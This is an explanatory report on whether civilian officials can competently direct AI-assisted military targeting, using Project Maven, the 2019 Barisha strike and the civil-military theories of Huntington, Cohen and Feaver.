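# Civilian Control of Military AI Targeting and the Competence of Civilian Officials

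## How a target is chosen and where civilian officials come in

Civilian control of the military is the principle that elected leaders and their appointees have the final say over the use of armed force. In the United States, the chain of command runs from the president through the secretary of defense, who heads the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025), to the generals and admirals who command forces in the field. The president and the secretary are civilian officials, meaning that they are not serving officers, though some are veterans. Other democracies have their own versions of this arrangement.

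Over the past decade, armed forces have begun to use machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples, to find targets, rank them and match weapons to them. Many of the officials in charge have never served in the military or worked with such software. Whether they can competently direct it depends a good deal on what "directing" means, which is easier to see by following a single target from the sensor to the damage report.

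### One vehicle in Barisha

One night in 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was riding home from an olive press with two friends. Most American sensors were pointed at the compound. Computer-vision software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to bring AI into targeting, detected their vehicle, which human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The helicopter attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reconstructs the episode from Barakat's interview with NPR and Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which disclosed the software's role seven years after the raid.

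How American officers handle a target depends on how much time they have. For planned strikes, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out a six-phase targeting cycle. The commander sets objectives, and staff develop and prioritise targets to meet them. Analysts work out what effects different weapons would have, and the commander then approves a list and assigns forces. In the fifth phase units plan and carry out the strikes, and in the sixth analysts assess the results. A target that turns up in the middle of an operation, as Barakat's vehicle did, goes through a compressed sequence within the fifth phase: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The same standards apply in principle, though the Joint Chiefs accept that staff may know less about such a target at the time of the strike.

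Militaries use machine learning mostly to find targets. A vision model, trained on large numbers of labelled images, marks objects in drone or satellite footage and gives each one a confidence score. A detection goes forward as a possible target only if its score exceeds a threshold that a person has set. These models are attractive because there is far more imagery than analysts can review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

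Analysts fix a target by establishing what and where it is, and track it by keeping sensors on it until the strike is over. Software helps by fusing data, which means putting drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports about one spot onto one map. It helps less with the question that mattered most in Barisha, which was who was in the vehicle, because a model can correctly detect a vehicle without identifying the people inside.

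The Joint Chiefs also use the word "target" for the step in which an attack is approved. Staff check that the attack would be lawful and would follow the rules of engagement, the orders that state when and against whom troops may use force. They also check the no-strike list of hospitals, schools and other protected places. They then estimate the harm to noncombatants (people who take no part in the fighting), choose a weapon and send a recommendation to whoever has the authority to approve the attack.

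Software now does part of this work too. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a tool from Palantir, which builds much of the Pentagon's targeting software. The tool searches a circle around a proposed target for homes, schools and hospitals. The user chooses the radius and the data sets. The no-strike list is always included, but its entries can be out of date, so the company wants to add phone locations and recent photographs. The search will miss a school that is absent from every chosen data set or lies just outside the radius.

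After the strike, analysts judge whether the weapon hit its target and had the intended effect. In Barisha that assessment is still in dispute. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. When NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but has never released the results.

A commander on the ground decided to attack in the middle of a raid, but civilian officials had shaped his decision well before that night. A president had ordered the raid, and in 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, had signed the memo that set up Maven. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) traces Maven's origin in detail.

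### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven has since produced the Maven Smart System, this report's recurring example of AI-assisted targeting. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Detections appear on the user's screen inside a yellow box. The user can select one, compare the aircraft or launchers within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, send the order and watch the result. Staff used to move detections manually between eight or nine separate systems. Large language models, chiefly Anthropic's Claude, have since been added to answer questions in plain English and look for patterns across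 thousands of detections.

Probasco found that in exercises by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. This widely quoted comparison covers speed and staffing, but not error rates. Army leaders also told her they wanted units to make 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. If 20 people split those decisions evenly, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

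*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users doubled between January and September 2026. A month later, the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including the reserves, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

### Recommending a target and selecting one

Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that detects, ranks or recommends targets and leaves approval to a person. A 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty in North Carolina shows how the work is meant to be divided. A program scanned satellite images, proposed a decommissioned tank as a target and prompted soldiers to confirm it. Once they did, the program sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024).

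An autonomous weapon system attacks without the confirmation. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that scholars most often cite the Department of Defense's definition, which comes from a directive updated in 2023. It says that the weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Such weapons, including missiles that home in on any radar transmitting in a given area, have existed for decades.

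Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems carry different risks. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that critics who object to "military AI" in general keep applying complaints about one kind of system to others where they do not hold. With an autonomous weapon, the main worry is whether the machine will behave reliably and predictably without supervision. With decision support, the worry is largely about the people using it, who may rely on a recommendation when other evidence should have raised doubt (automation bias), or let the software take over a choice that they are answerable for. That second risk is most serious with a system like Israel's Lavender, which, according to Israeli intelligence analysts, scores individual people on how likely they are to pose a threat and ranks them for possible attack. A post on the law and policy blog of the International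 Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) distinguishes the systems by how a misidentification causes harm, which is direct with an autonomous weapon but depends on what a person then does with the output of a decision-support system.

The rules for weapon systems also differ from those for software that gives an officer recommendations. The 2023 directive requires designers of weapon systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons. Recommendation software falls mostly under the general law of war and ordinary targeting doctrine. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (CNN, 2026), Lyngaas reports that the law of war makes commanders responsible for their strikes but sets no explicit limit on where in the process they may use AI.

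The boundary between autonomous weapons and decision support is not always clear. Ukrainian firms sell modules that let a drone finish attacking a target chosen by a person, even after jamming has cut its link to the pilot. The distinction still matters because it changes how civilian officials can exercise control. They can examine an autonomous weapon before it enters service and refuse it. With decision support, an officer, often a fairly junior one, performs the human check, and officials can influence it only indirectly, through the thresholds, staffing and pace they demand.

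### Where civilian officials decide

The largest decision is whether to fight and for what purpose. The targeting cycle starts with guidance from the president and the secretary. Commanders derive their objectives from that guidance, and every target has to serve one of those objectives. An official can do this part well without knowing anything about neural networks, but does need a realistic idea of what bombing can achieve.

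Civilian officials also limit how the military fights by approving rules of engagement and casualty thresholds. A casualty threshold is the number of expected noncombatant deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher authority. Under the 2018 doctrine, a target goes to the secretary of defense or the president when the expected harm exceeds the criteria for that theatre of war, or when a strike could have serious diplomatic consequences. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run each region, normally write those criteria into their plans and orders. Officers' criteria therefore determine which cases reach a civilian official, and officers' staffs produce the casualty estimates that come with them. An official who wants to review more cases has to get the criteria changed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against deciding by the casualty estimate alone, so officials must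 also judge what the target is worth.

Officials can also reserve approval of particular strikes for senior leaders or delegate it. David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the four-star general at Central Command had to approve every bomb in the first months, and that the United States missed a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because of the restrictions. Planners told him that approving a target in Syria in 2015 could take more than 45 days, because for some targets policy required complete certainty that nobody else would be harmed. Deptula was among those who had to wait for approval, and he gives more attention to missed targets than to people the delays may have spared. But time has become a bigger constraint since then. In the 2026 war with Iran, the US military struck 13,000 targets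 in 38 days by the Pentagon's count, or about one every four minutes. No secretary of defense can review every strike at that pace, so civilians mainly decide which few need higher approval.

Approving a weapon is a different job, closer to engineering. Wood and colleagues discuss a South Korean anti-tank missile whose makers trained its targeting algorithm on more than 800,000 image frames. They point out that this amounts to less than ten hours of film, and ask whether it is enough for a weapon that will probably kill people. The comparison is a little unfair, since carefully chosen stills vary far more than continuous film, and they acknowledge that the developers probably chose them with care. An official reviewing the weapon would have to know to ask which images were used, what weather they showed, and what decoys they included.

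Civilian officials may have influenced how American forces choose targets more through purchasing than through any other decision. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered the department to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a permanent place in the budget. The budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system.

Contract terms can matter as much as the money. Anthropic refused to accept wording that would have allowed "any lawful use" of Claude and removed the company's restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered agencies to drop its models within six months, as CSIS recounts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already said that he would reject models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In the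 same period, Admiral Frank Bradley, who commands US special operations forces, told a conference that troops had to be "very careful" about how they brought AI into the use of lethal force, AP reported. In public, at least, the officer was more cautious than the civilian, the reverse of what some might expect.

Legislators come in last, and mostly from outside the targeting process. Congress decides on funding, including a pending request for secure government data centres to run military AI, and can write duties into law. In 2018 it required the Pentagon to create a centre to reduce harm to noncombatants. The second Trump administration has tried to close the centre, but according to a defence official it cannot do so unless Congress repeals the requirement. Members also ask questions, as some Democrats have done about whether AI contributed to a strike on an Iranian school, but they have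 to know which records to ask for to get a useful answer.

### Three kinds of competence

These tasks draw on different knowledge, so an official who is good at one may be poor at another. Political judgement means deciding whether a war is worth fighting and what risk to noncombatants a given aim can justify, and anticipating how allies and voters will react. Military knowledge covers what weapons and units can do, how a staff works, and how changing one part of a plan affects the rest. The Joint Chiefs caution, for instance, that removing a single target can make a whole list ineffective, which an official striking targets from the list might not suspect. Technical understanding of models means knowing what a score stands for, what data a system was trained on, and when its performance is likely to drop.

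The Barisha strike required three kinds of judgment. Someone had to decide that capturing or killing Baghdadi justified a raid in an inhabited village, and someone had to judge quickly what a vehicle moving near a firefight probably meant. Someone also should have known how much could be concluded from a detection.

A person's career does not determine which of these kinds of knowledge they have. Probasco credits Maven's success to "trilingual" leaders, who understood military operations, the technology and government contracting. Work, a civilian official when he signed the memo, had commanded artillery as a Marine. Trilingual leaders are rare, but a department can hire people with contracting skills. People can also gain technical understanding outside a laboratory. In the 18th Airborne Corps, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the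 developers to improve it.

There are roughly four schools of thought on who should direct such systems. The first, following the political scientist Samuel Huntington, would have civilian officials set the aims of a war and leave targeting to professional officers. The second, closer to the historian Eliot Cohen, wants officials to question officers about anything, including targets, and to choose the targets themselves when they see reason to. The third is more pessimistic and expects real control to pass gradually to the officers who run the systems and the companies that build them, regardless of who formally holds it. The fourth would have officials control the systems mainly through rules set in advance, covering what the systems may do and who must approve it, so that less depends on anyone's judgement during a war.

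## The case for leaving targeting to professional officers

Samuel Huntington published *The Soldier and the State* in 1957, when the United States was keeping large permanent forces to face the Soviet Union and many Americans still distrusted standing armies. In *The Civil-Military Problematique*, Feaver (1996) describes the problem as making the armed forces strong enough to do anything civilians ask and subordinate enough to do only what civilians authorise. Huntington's solution was to define an area of military work, let officers run it, and expect them to stay out of everything else.

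American officers still learn Huntington's theory of separate military and civilian spheres early. In *Paradoxes of Professionalism*, the political scientist Risa Brooks (2020) quotes a former commandant of the Army War College, who wrote that soldiers grow up with it from "their time as junior lieutenants". Brooks thinks the theory is a mistake, and her critique is the most useful test of it.

### From profession to obedience

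Huntington starts from the claim that officers form a profession in the same sense as doctors and lawyers. *The Profession of Arms* (Swain and Pierce, 2017), a chapter of a handbook for US officers, explains the three features he looked for. An officer's expertise is "the management of violence", which covers organising, equipping and training a force, planning its activities, and directing it in and out of combat. Officers study this throughout their careers, and society trusts them to apply it at their own discretion. Responsibility means that they use this expertise for society and not for themselves. Corporateness means that officers see themselves as a group apart. They also have a large say in who joins, who is promoted and who must leave.

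Samuel Huntington defined the military profession narrowly enough to exclude military surgeons, whose profession is medicine, according to Citizendium's entry on his book *The Soldier and the State*.

Professional officers have reason to obey civilians because an officer whose promotion depends on how other officers judge his work has little to gain from courting politicians. Huntington wanted officers to be "politically sterile and neutral", and he expected such a corps to serve any civilian group that had come to power legitimately. Isolation from politics should also make officers better at fighting, since they can spend their careers on it without adjusting their plans to please a party. Civilians give officers autonomy and get obedience and skill in return. The Ashbrook Center's *Democracy at Arms* describes the result as maximising subordination and fighting power together. This makes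 the theory very attractive, because a government could otherwise make its army safe only by weakening it.

Officers' autonomy has limits, and civilians still decide whether to fight and for what. If a commander made a decision on military grounds and then discovered that it had political consequences, Huntington wanted the commander to defer to civilians. He also thought professional standards justified disobedience if a statesman ordered something militarily absurd that had no political implications, though few bombing orders would meet that condition.

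Huntington called this arrangement objective control. The alternative, subjective control, increases the power of civilian groups over the military and makes officers share those groups' interests and values. He described the military as a tool of the state under objective control and a mirror of the state under subjective control. He objected to subjective control because civilians are never a single group. A party or branch of government that seeks more civilian power usually wants more power for itself, and it will want officers who think as it does.

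Canada chose subjective control, according to *Huntington in Canada*. Its armed forces have argued for objective control since 1963, but political leaders have largely ignored their requests for more independence. The article examines a dispute over "civilianization", an inquiry into the forces' conduct in Somalia, and diversity legislation. It finds that subjective control led to shirking by the military and alienated the military from Canadian society. The shirking is weak evidence against subjective control, though. Brooks cites later work by Feaver, who found that American officers also shirked during the Cold War, despite their professionalism.

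### Two ways to control a targeting system

Applied to a system such as Maven, objective control would have the president and the secretary of defense state what the war is for, how much harm to noncombatants they will accept, and which places are off limits. Officers would choose the software, test it, set the confidence threshold, decide how many people check each detection, and approve the strikes. (Critics dispute that a threshold is a purely military setting, since it also expresses a view about which errors matter most.)

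President Trump came fairly close to leaving targeting to officers in his first term, though without much AI. According to Brooks, Trump loosened rules of engagement in Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen or let commanders write them, and reduced the need for senior approval of drone strikes. Trump said of the officers fighting Islamic State, "They don't have to call me to get approval to go into battle." Brooks counts this as a loss of civilian control. Hoffman and Schake (2026) are less sure, and ask in *A Wake for Objective Control* whether the military really had undue influence in those years, or whether civilian officials were unresponsive and let officers outmanoeuvre them.

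One reason to leave targeting to officers is that they are closer to the sensor and know more about what it shows. They can also act in time, whereas waiting for higher authority can cause harmful delays, such as the long approvals that Deptula complained of in Syria. Deferring to officers also has public support. In a 2013 survey that Brooks cites, 83 percent of civilians agreed that a president at war should basically follow the generals' advice.

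Another reason to leave targeting to professional officers is that it protects honest advice. Coletta and Crosbie (2021), in *Janowitz and Huntington—Better Together*, credit objective control with preserving "unvarnished military expertise" whichever party holds the White House. They were answering critics of Huntington other than Brooks, but the point applies well to targeting software. If a detection model starts to confuse tractors with rocket launchers in dusty weather, the officer who notices should be able to tell a secretary who wants more strikes as easily as one who wants fewer. That may be hard if the officer's promotion depends on the secretary's favour.

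Under subjective control, a secretary would instead influence targeting by choosing the people involved. The secretary could promote commanders known for caution and dismiss those known for aggression, or do the reverse, and could pick military lawyers who read the law of war in a particular way. None of this would require the secretary to understand software or look at a target. An officer with about a minute to judge a detection would already know which kind of mistake would do more harm to their career.

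Huntington's argument can be taken one step further by treating the model itself as something whose values officials can shape. In January 2026 Hegseth told SpaceX employees that he wanted systems "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications", AP reported. Developers train language models to refuse some requests, so a demand about how they tune a model has an effect a little like choosing which officers to promote.

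This extends Huntington's argument, which was about people, to AI models, and the fit is imperfect. Officers have careers and colleagues and can resign, whereas a developer can change a model's behaviour in every headquarters at once. Hegseth's demand could even look like objective control, since removing a company's restrictions might leave officers free to decide which lawful uses are wise. One way to tell whether it is would be to see if he let officers keep a restriction that they found useful and he did not.

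### Setting autonomy like an air-defence battery

The most practical modern version of the case comes from air defence. *Machines Under Command*, an essay in The American Mind, a magazine of the conservative Claremont Institute, proposes that commanders set a weapon's level of autonomy as they already set weapons-control levels. Under "weapons hold", a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire at targets it has positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. The commander picks a level for the mission and surroundings, and soldiers do not ask permission for every shot.

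The essay applies this to one autonomous weapon in two places. In a declared war zone in the Taiwan Strait, its targets would be warships, which are large and distinctive, and few merchant ships would be around, so a commander could reasonably set it to tight or free. In central Tehran, where fighters and noncombatants share the streets, it should be on hold, with a person authorising each attack. The military would write this into its doctrine and reserve the loosest levels for places where targets are easy to tell from bystanders.

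The essay argues that commanders can be trusted with this choice because they already make it for human crews, where a wrong choice also kills noncombatants. A commander who sets an autonomous weapon to "weapons free" would be responsible for the consequences in the same way.

A weapons-control level has advantages for a civilian official because an identifiable person is responsible for it, and a secretary who has never trained a model can understand it and ask who set it. It also fits the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires designers to keep each engagement within the time and area that the commander intended.

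But "tight" is only as strict as the test for positive identification. For a vision model, that test may be just a score above a threshold, and a commander who does not know how often the model is wrong at that score has little idea how strict "tight" is. The Taiwan Strait example is also harder than it looks, because the strait is a busy shipping route in peacetime and someone would have to establish that the merchant ships had left.

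The levels help even less with decision-support software, because a person already approves every strike. Two men died in the Barisha attack even though a commander's approval had satisfied the rule for weapons hold.

### Where ends and means meet

Huntington's scheme requires people to agree on which decisions are political and which are military. Brooks argues that they often can't, and that trying to does harm. She quotes General Martin Dempsey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, on how differently officers and elected officials work. Officers learn to start from a clear objective and build a campaign towards it, while elected officials first ask what options they have and then work backwards to an objective. A president deciding what an air campaign should achieve would want to know early on how many targets the staff can find in a week, and how sure they can be about them.

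Brooks's main example is the 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan. President Obama's stated goal was to stop al-Qaeda from attacking the United States. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, wanted 40,000 more troops for a campaign against the Taliban insurgency. Officials asked him what he meant by "defeat", a word he had used repeatedly in his report, and he said he really meant "degrade". They asked if he would then need fewer troops, and he said no. Ten years later he recalled telling his staff: "We are technicians. We are going to use the Sam Huntington model here." She concludes that McChrystal thought the war's larger success was someone else's job.

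*The Process Is Working* (2021), a reply to a later article by Brooks and her co-authors, disputes this reading of the review. Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, and Michèle Flournoy, his undersecretary for policy, had helped develop the strategy and supported it throughout, so the quarrel was between the Pentagon and the White House, with civilian officials on both sides. This fair correction weakens Afghanistan as an example of generals cornering a president. It gives less support to the idea that ends can be separated from means. By Brooks's account, Gates himself later told Obama that the aim should change from "defeat" to "degrade", so an argument about a military plan led him to revise the purpose of the war.

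Other scholars had reached similar conclusions about objective control. Garofano (2008), in *Effective Advice in Decisions for War*, blames it for inaccurate assessments before wars and proposes open debate among civilian and military leaders. In Eliot Cohen's stronger version, the "unequal dialogue," civilians also get the last word on any military question. *Saving Samuel Huntington and the Need for Pragmatic Civil–Military Relations* takes a middle position and would keep objective control for certain conditions and operations.

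For AI targeting, the middle position seems the most defensible. A crew shooting down missiles aimed at its own ship is doing close to purely military work, and no minister could add much in the seconds available. A strike on a government building in a capital has political consequences, even if the software is identical. Sorting these cases in time is difficult. Huntington expects a commander who notices a political consequence to leave the decision to civilians, but at the pace of the 2026 war with Iran, the commander might notice it only after the strike.

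### Whose expertise it is

Huntington argued that officers deserve autonomy because they know their work better than anyone else. In *Power, Expertise and the Military Profession* (1963), he wrote that new technology had made managing violence more skilled and more difficult. This could be read as support for leaving it to specialists, though he also thought that the shift to nuclear deterrence required new methods of civilian control.

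Swain and Pierce write that no officer had any experience of using nuclear weapons to prevent a war, so economists, game theorists and historians claimed to know at least as much as officers did. Civilians wrote the classic texts on nuclear strategy. Officers would still carry out a nuclear war, but under close oversight. Better communications also allowed presidents and their aides to involve themselves in other operations. In their account, the military lost much of its autonomy because the most important knowledge was no longer military.

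AI targeting repeats part of this history. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude through Maven during the Iran war. The people who know most about how Claude was trained work for a company in San Francisco. By the rule Huntington applied to surgeons, even a machine-learning engineer in uniform would arguably not belong to the officer's profession.

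The comparison with nuclear strategy is limited, however. No two nuclear-armed powers had fought a nuclear war, so a theorist knew about as much about it as a general. Officers do have experience of working out whether a truck on a road at night is carrying rockets or olives, and soldiers noticed the weather problem in the 18th Airborne Corps's algorithm. Targeting with AI requires both the theorist's kind of knowledge and the officer's, and finding that officers lack one does not give it to a civilian official.

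Officers could learn more about the technical side of AI targeting. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, recommends some AI literacy for all leaders and specialised officers to support them. Australia, Britain and the United States have already trialled an "AI officer" who supervises algorithmic decisions. The article also suggests exercises in which the software makes plausible but flawed recommendations, so that officers can practise rejecting them.

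The same article warns that officers who depend on machine-generated plans may lose the ability to analyse a situation without them. That would be a problem for Huntington's case, because civilians are supposed to defer to officers for their judgement, and officers may have less of it as they hand more over to the software.

### Who answers for a bad strike

Autonomy is easier to accept if officers are held accountable for their mistakes. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), gives the traditional example of a Navy captain who is relieved of command because her ship negligently collided with another while she was asleep. She was responsible for building a crew that could sail safely without her. Filler applies the same standard to AI. A commander who authorises a system to attack certain kinds of target within set limits has delegated the execution but is still responsible.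 The commander therefore has to do most of the hard thinking earlier, when writing the limits.

Filler doubts that institutions will always hold to this. Confidence scores and procedural checks can work as a "moral car wash", after which a leader feels that a killing was technically authorised and not personally chosen. Senior people can say they lacked the knowledge or control to prevent an error, and the blame moves down to the operator. The Australian article calls the operator's position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. It favours the practice of Australian artillery units, which let a computer generate firing data but require an independent manual check against maps before anyone fires.

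The captain's case is persuasive partly because a collision is hard to hide, while a mistaken strike in a distant village is much easier to leave unexplained, as the unresolved dispute over Barisha suggests. Brooks also reports that during the first Trump administration, the command in Afghanistan made casualty figures for local forces secret and stopped its regular assessments of how much territory the Taliban controlled. The Navy, the source of Filler's example, also classified its accident record.

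Brooks adds that Huntington's division of labour gives officers an excuse when a war goes badly, because they can blame civilians who refused some of the troops or time they asked for. McChrystal told his staff, "We don't own this war."

AI could make it easier to assign responsibility. Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for what happened. Software can record what it recommended and which options the user rejected, often in more detail than a tired officer could remember, but somebody still has to read the record and act on it. If only officers may do so, the public has to trust the profession to judge itself, whereas if civilian officials do it, they intrude to some extent on the military sphere that Huntington wanted them to leave alone.

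### A secretary pressing for speed and an admiral urging care

Public statements in 2025 and 2026 largely ran opposite to the common assumption in arguments about civilian control that officers want to use force and officials hold them back. Hegseth, a former National Guard officer, told special operations troops in Tampa in May 2025 that AI-enabled targeting platforms needed to reach the field quickly. According to Taylor (2025), in *SecDef*, Hegseth praised the troops for working "like a tech startup" and being willing to fail and learn from it.

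A year later, also at a special operations conference in Tampa, Admiral Bradley gave the warning quoted earlier about care. AP reports that he could imagine AI choosing targets in future, but only if people were confident that "it's going to deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". His command's senior enlisted leader talked about using AI for administrative work, while a Pentagon official, asked about Bradley's remarks, talked about finding and striking targets faster. Hegseth kept up the pressure. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that by October he and the service secretaries were promoting the new command, which would have a component in each service.

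A few speeches are thin evidence about how either man decides, and Bradley was not opposing AI. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told AP that the military treats new technology more cautiously than the public thinks, because commanders want their missions to succeed and hitting the wrong people is a failure. But other officers, including Deptula, have wanted fewer restrictions, and Brooks notes that many in the military applauded the freedom Trump gave them in his first term, so neither officers nor civilian officials seem to be reliably more restrained.

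Huntington's theory is consistent with that, because it does not depend on civilians being the cautious ones. Officers, as he describes them, serve an impatient government as readily as a careful one. In principle, the theory would even give Bradley some protection. Huntington included "equipping" a force in the management of violence, so officers ought to largely decide how soon troops get a new targeting system. American law, however, assigns equipping to the military departments, which civilian secretaries run.

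Under Huntington's model, if Hegseth insisted on fielding targeting software quickly, Bradley could advise against it but would have to obey. Huntington's exception for absurd orders would hardly apply, because the order has obvious political implications. In *Military Officers as Neo-Classical Professionals* (2023), the law professor Rob Atkinson considers this a serious flaw. He argues that professionals have a duty to use their knowledge for the people they serve, and that Huntington overlooked their duty to stop those people from abusing it. How well the model works therefore depends on whether the civilians in charge are wise statesmen or mere politicians.

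Atkinson's second duty would give a cautious admiral grounds to refuse a secretary's order to hurry, but it would also give an aggressive admiral grounds to refuse an order to slow down. Many officers may already feel entitled to refuse. In the 2013 survey, 23 percent of retired senior officers thought an officer should resist an unwise order even at the risk of a court-martial, and 63 percent thought it appropriate to leave the service in protest, up from 28 percent in the late 1990s.

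## The case for civilian officials questioning and choosing targets

In Eliot Cohen's view, a secretary who wants speed and an admiral who wants care should argue out their disagreement in private before anyone gives an order. Cohen was a professor of strategy at Johns Hopkins University when he published *Supreme Command* (2002), a study of Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion as wartime leaders. He thinks they won partly because they did not leave the fighting to the generals, and that less gifted politicians should not do so either.

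### Why leaders should probe

Cohen (2002), in *Supreme Command in the 21st Century*, an article based on his book, describes the "normal theory" of civil-military relations. Under this theory, which is close to Huntington's objective control, politicians step in only to replace a commander who fails. Cohen says that politicians almost never keep to it, and that the best democratic war leaders questioned, nagged and sometimes bullied their generals, although they rarely overruled them. The generals often hated it. At a parade to celebrate the end of the American Civil War, General Sherman refused to shake hands with Edwin Stanton, the secretary of war.

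Cohen calls the relationship between civilian leaders and military officers the unequal dialogue. Connelly (2010), in *The Unequal Professional Dialogue*, describes it as a conversation that must be candid, and sometimes offensively blunt, but in which the two sides are never equals. An officer may tell the president that a plan is foolish, but the president still decides.

Cohen's main reason is that war is political throughout, including in details that look purely technical. Churchill had to preside over a decision about whether to raise the speed of Atlantic convoys by two knots. Ships in a faster convoy were safer, but those too slow to join ran greater risks alone. Britain depended on every cargo, so deciding whose risk to increase was a political choice. Setting a confidence threshold in a targeting system also shifts risk from some people to others.

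Officers also disagree, so deferring to "the military" can mean deferring to whichever officer happens to be in charge. In PBS NewsHour's *Conversation Supreme Command*, Cohen describes a dispute inside the Royal Air Force over "Window", strips of foil that bombers could drop to confuse German radar. Bomber commanders wanted to use it because it would save crews. The officers defending British cities objected that the Germans would learn the trick and use it against Britain. Both groups were right about their own part of the war, and the air force could not settle the question, so it went to Churchill.

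Cohen adds that officers who rise in peacetime may turn out to be too narrow or indecisive for war, or unlucky. A leader has to replace such officers, and can only judge them by arguing with them.

His best example of probing comes from January 1941, when Britain expected a German invasion in the spring. Churchill received a report of an exercise in which the invaders had done very well. He demanded to know how many ships and aircraft the planners had given the Germans, what losses they had assumed, and where the invaders got their fuel. The war cabinet was about to decide whether to send tanks to North Africa or keep them at home, so a pessimistic assumption could have affected the campaign there. Churchill needed to find out which assumptions the result depended on, and he could do that without being better than his staff at running exercises.

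Sometimes leaders went further and told officers what to attack. During the 1991 Gulf War, civilian officials made Central Command use aircraft to hunt Iraq's mobile missile launchers. Iraq was firing the missiles at Israel, and the officials wanted to keep Israel out of the war. A commander who ranked targets only by their effect on the Iraqi army would probably have given the launchers a much lower priority.

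Margaret Warner, who interviewed Cohen for PBS NewsHour, pointed out that he had picked four exceptional men. He answered that Lincoln impressed him with his common sense. Lincoln had served in the military for about a month, without hearing a shot fired in anger, but he kept asking what the generals were trying to do and how they would do it. Cohen thinks an average politician can manage that. He may be right, but all four leaders won their wars, so studying them does not reveal how often constant questioning makes things worse.

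Cohen sets limits on the method, which he calls "selective meddling". In 2002 he thought the stakes in America's recent wars had not been high enough for politicians to settle operational disputes between officers. Martin (2002), in *Author Argues For Strong President During Wartime*, reports a Harvard debate in which Tad Oelstrom, a retired air force general, broadly accepted close presidential control but said generals had good reasons to be wary of too much interference.

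### Officers who disagree

Cohen may seem to recommend the subjective control that Huntington warned against. Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* describes subjective control as the systematic violation of the autonomy that a professional military needs. By that description, a prime minister who interrogates his staff about German fuel supplies is exercising subjective control.

Huntington's own definition is narrower, because it is about making officers share the civilians' values, while Cohen's leaders needed officers who did not share their views. According to the Claremont Review of Books' review of *Supreme Command*, all four leaders tolerated and even promoted men who disagreed with them. The head of the Royal Air Force once stopped to apologise for yelling at Churchill, who told him that "in war, you don't have to be nice, you just have to be right." An officer picked for his loyalty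 would be useless in such a conversation, because he would only repeat what the leader already believed.

Cohen is suspicious even of harmony between civilian leaders and military officers. General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam for four years, wrote that he had never known a more thoughtful and considerate man than President Lyndon Johnson. Cohen takes this as a sign that both men had mismanaged their relationship.

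In practice, outsiders may struggle to distinguish Cohen's approach from subjective control, because he also wants leaders to dismiss generals who are not up to the job. A secretary who removes an officer for misjudging how well a targeting model works is following Cohen's advice, but one who removes her for reporting that it works badly is exercising subjective control.

Americans disagree about which theory their system follows. Michèle Flournoy, a former undersecretary of defense, said that they live "in an Eliot Cohen world". Donnelly (2016) replies that the defence establishment praises energetic oversight but still behaves as Huntington prescribed, keeping a rigid line between the civilian and military spheres. At least some senior officers now study both views, because the National Defense University assigns parts of Cohen's book in its Capstone course for new generals and admirals.

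### The right to be wrong

Cohen argues that leaders make better decisions when they question their officers. Peter Feaver defends civilian authority even if it leads to worse decisions, saying that civilians have a right to be wrong. If a president and a general disagree about bombing a power station and the general is correct, the president's decision still stands, because voters can remove the president but not the general.

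In *Right or Wrong*, Feaver (2025) revisits his own theory after 30 years and judges it right enough in theory but perhaps not in practice. He calls civilians' right to be wrong the principal norm for democracies, and he thinks it strains military professionalism. The strain is understandable, since an officer who is sure an order is mistaken has to carry it out anyway. Feaver wants future scholars to concentrate on the norms that build trust between civilians and the military.

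Civilian officials' right to be wrong gives them the authority to decide, whether or not they are good at it. A secretary who has never heard of a confidence score has the same authority over Maven as one who helped write the software.

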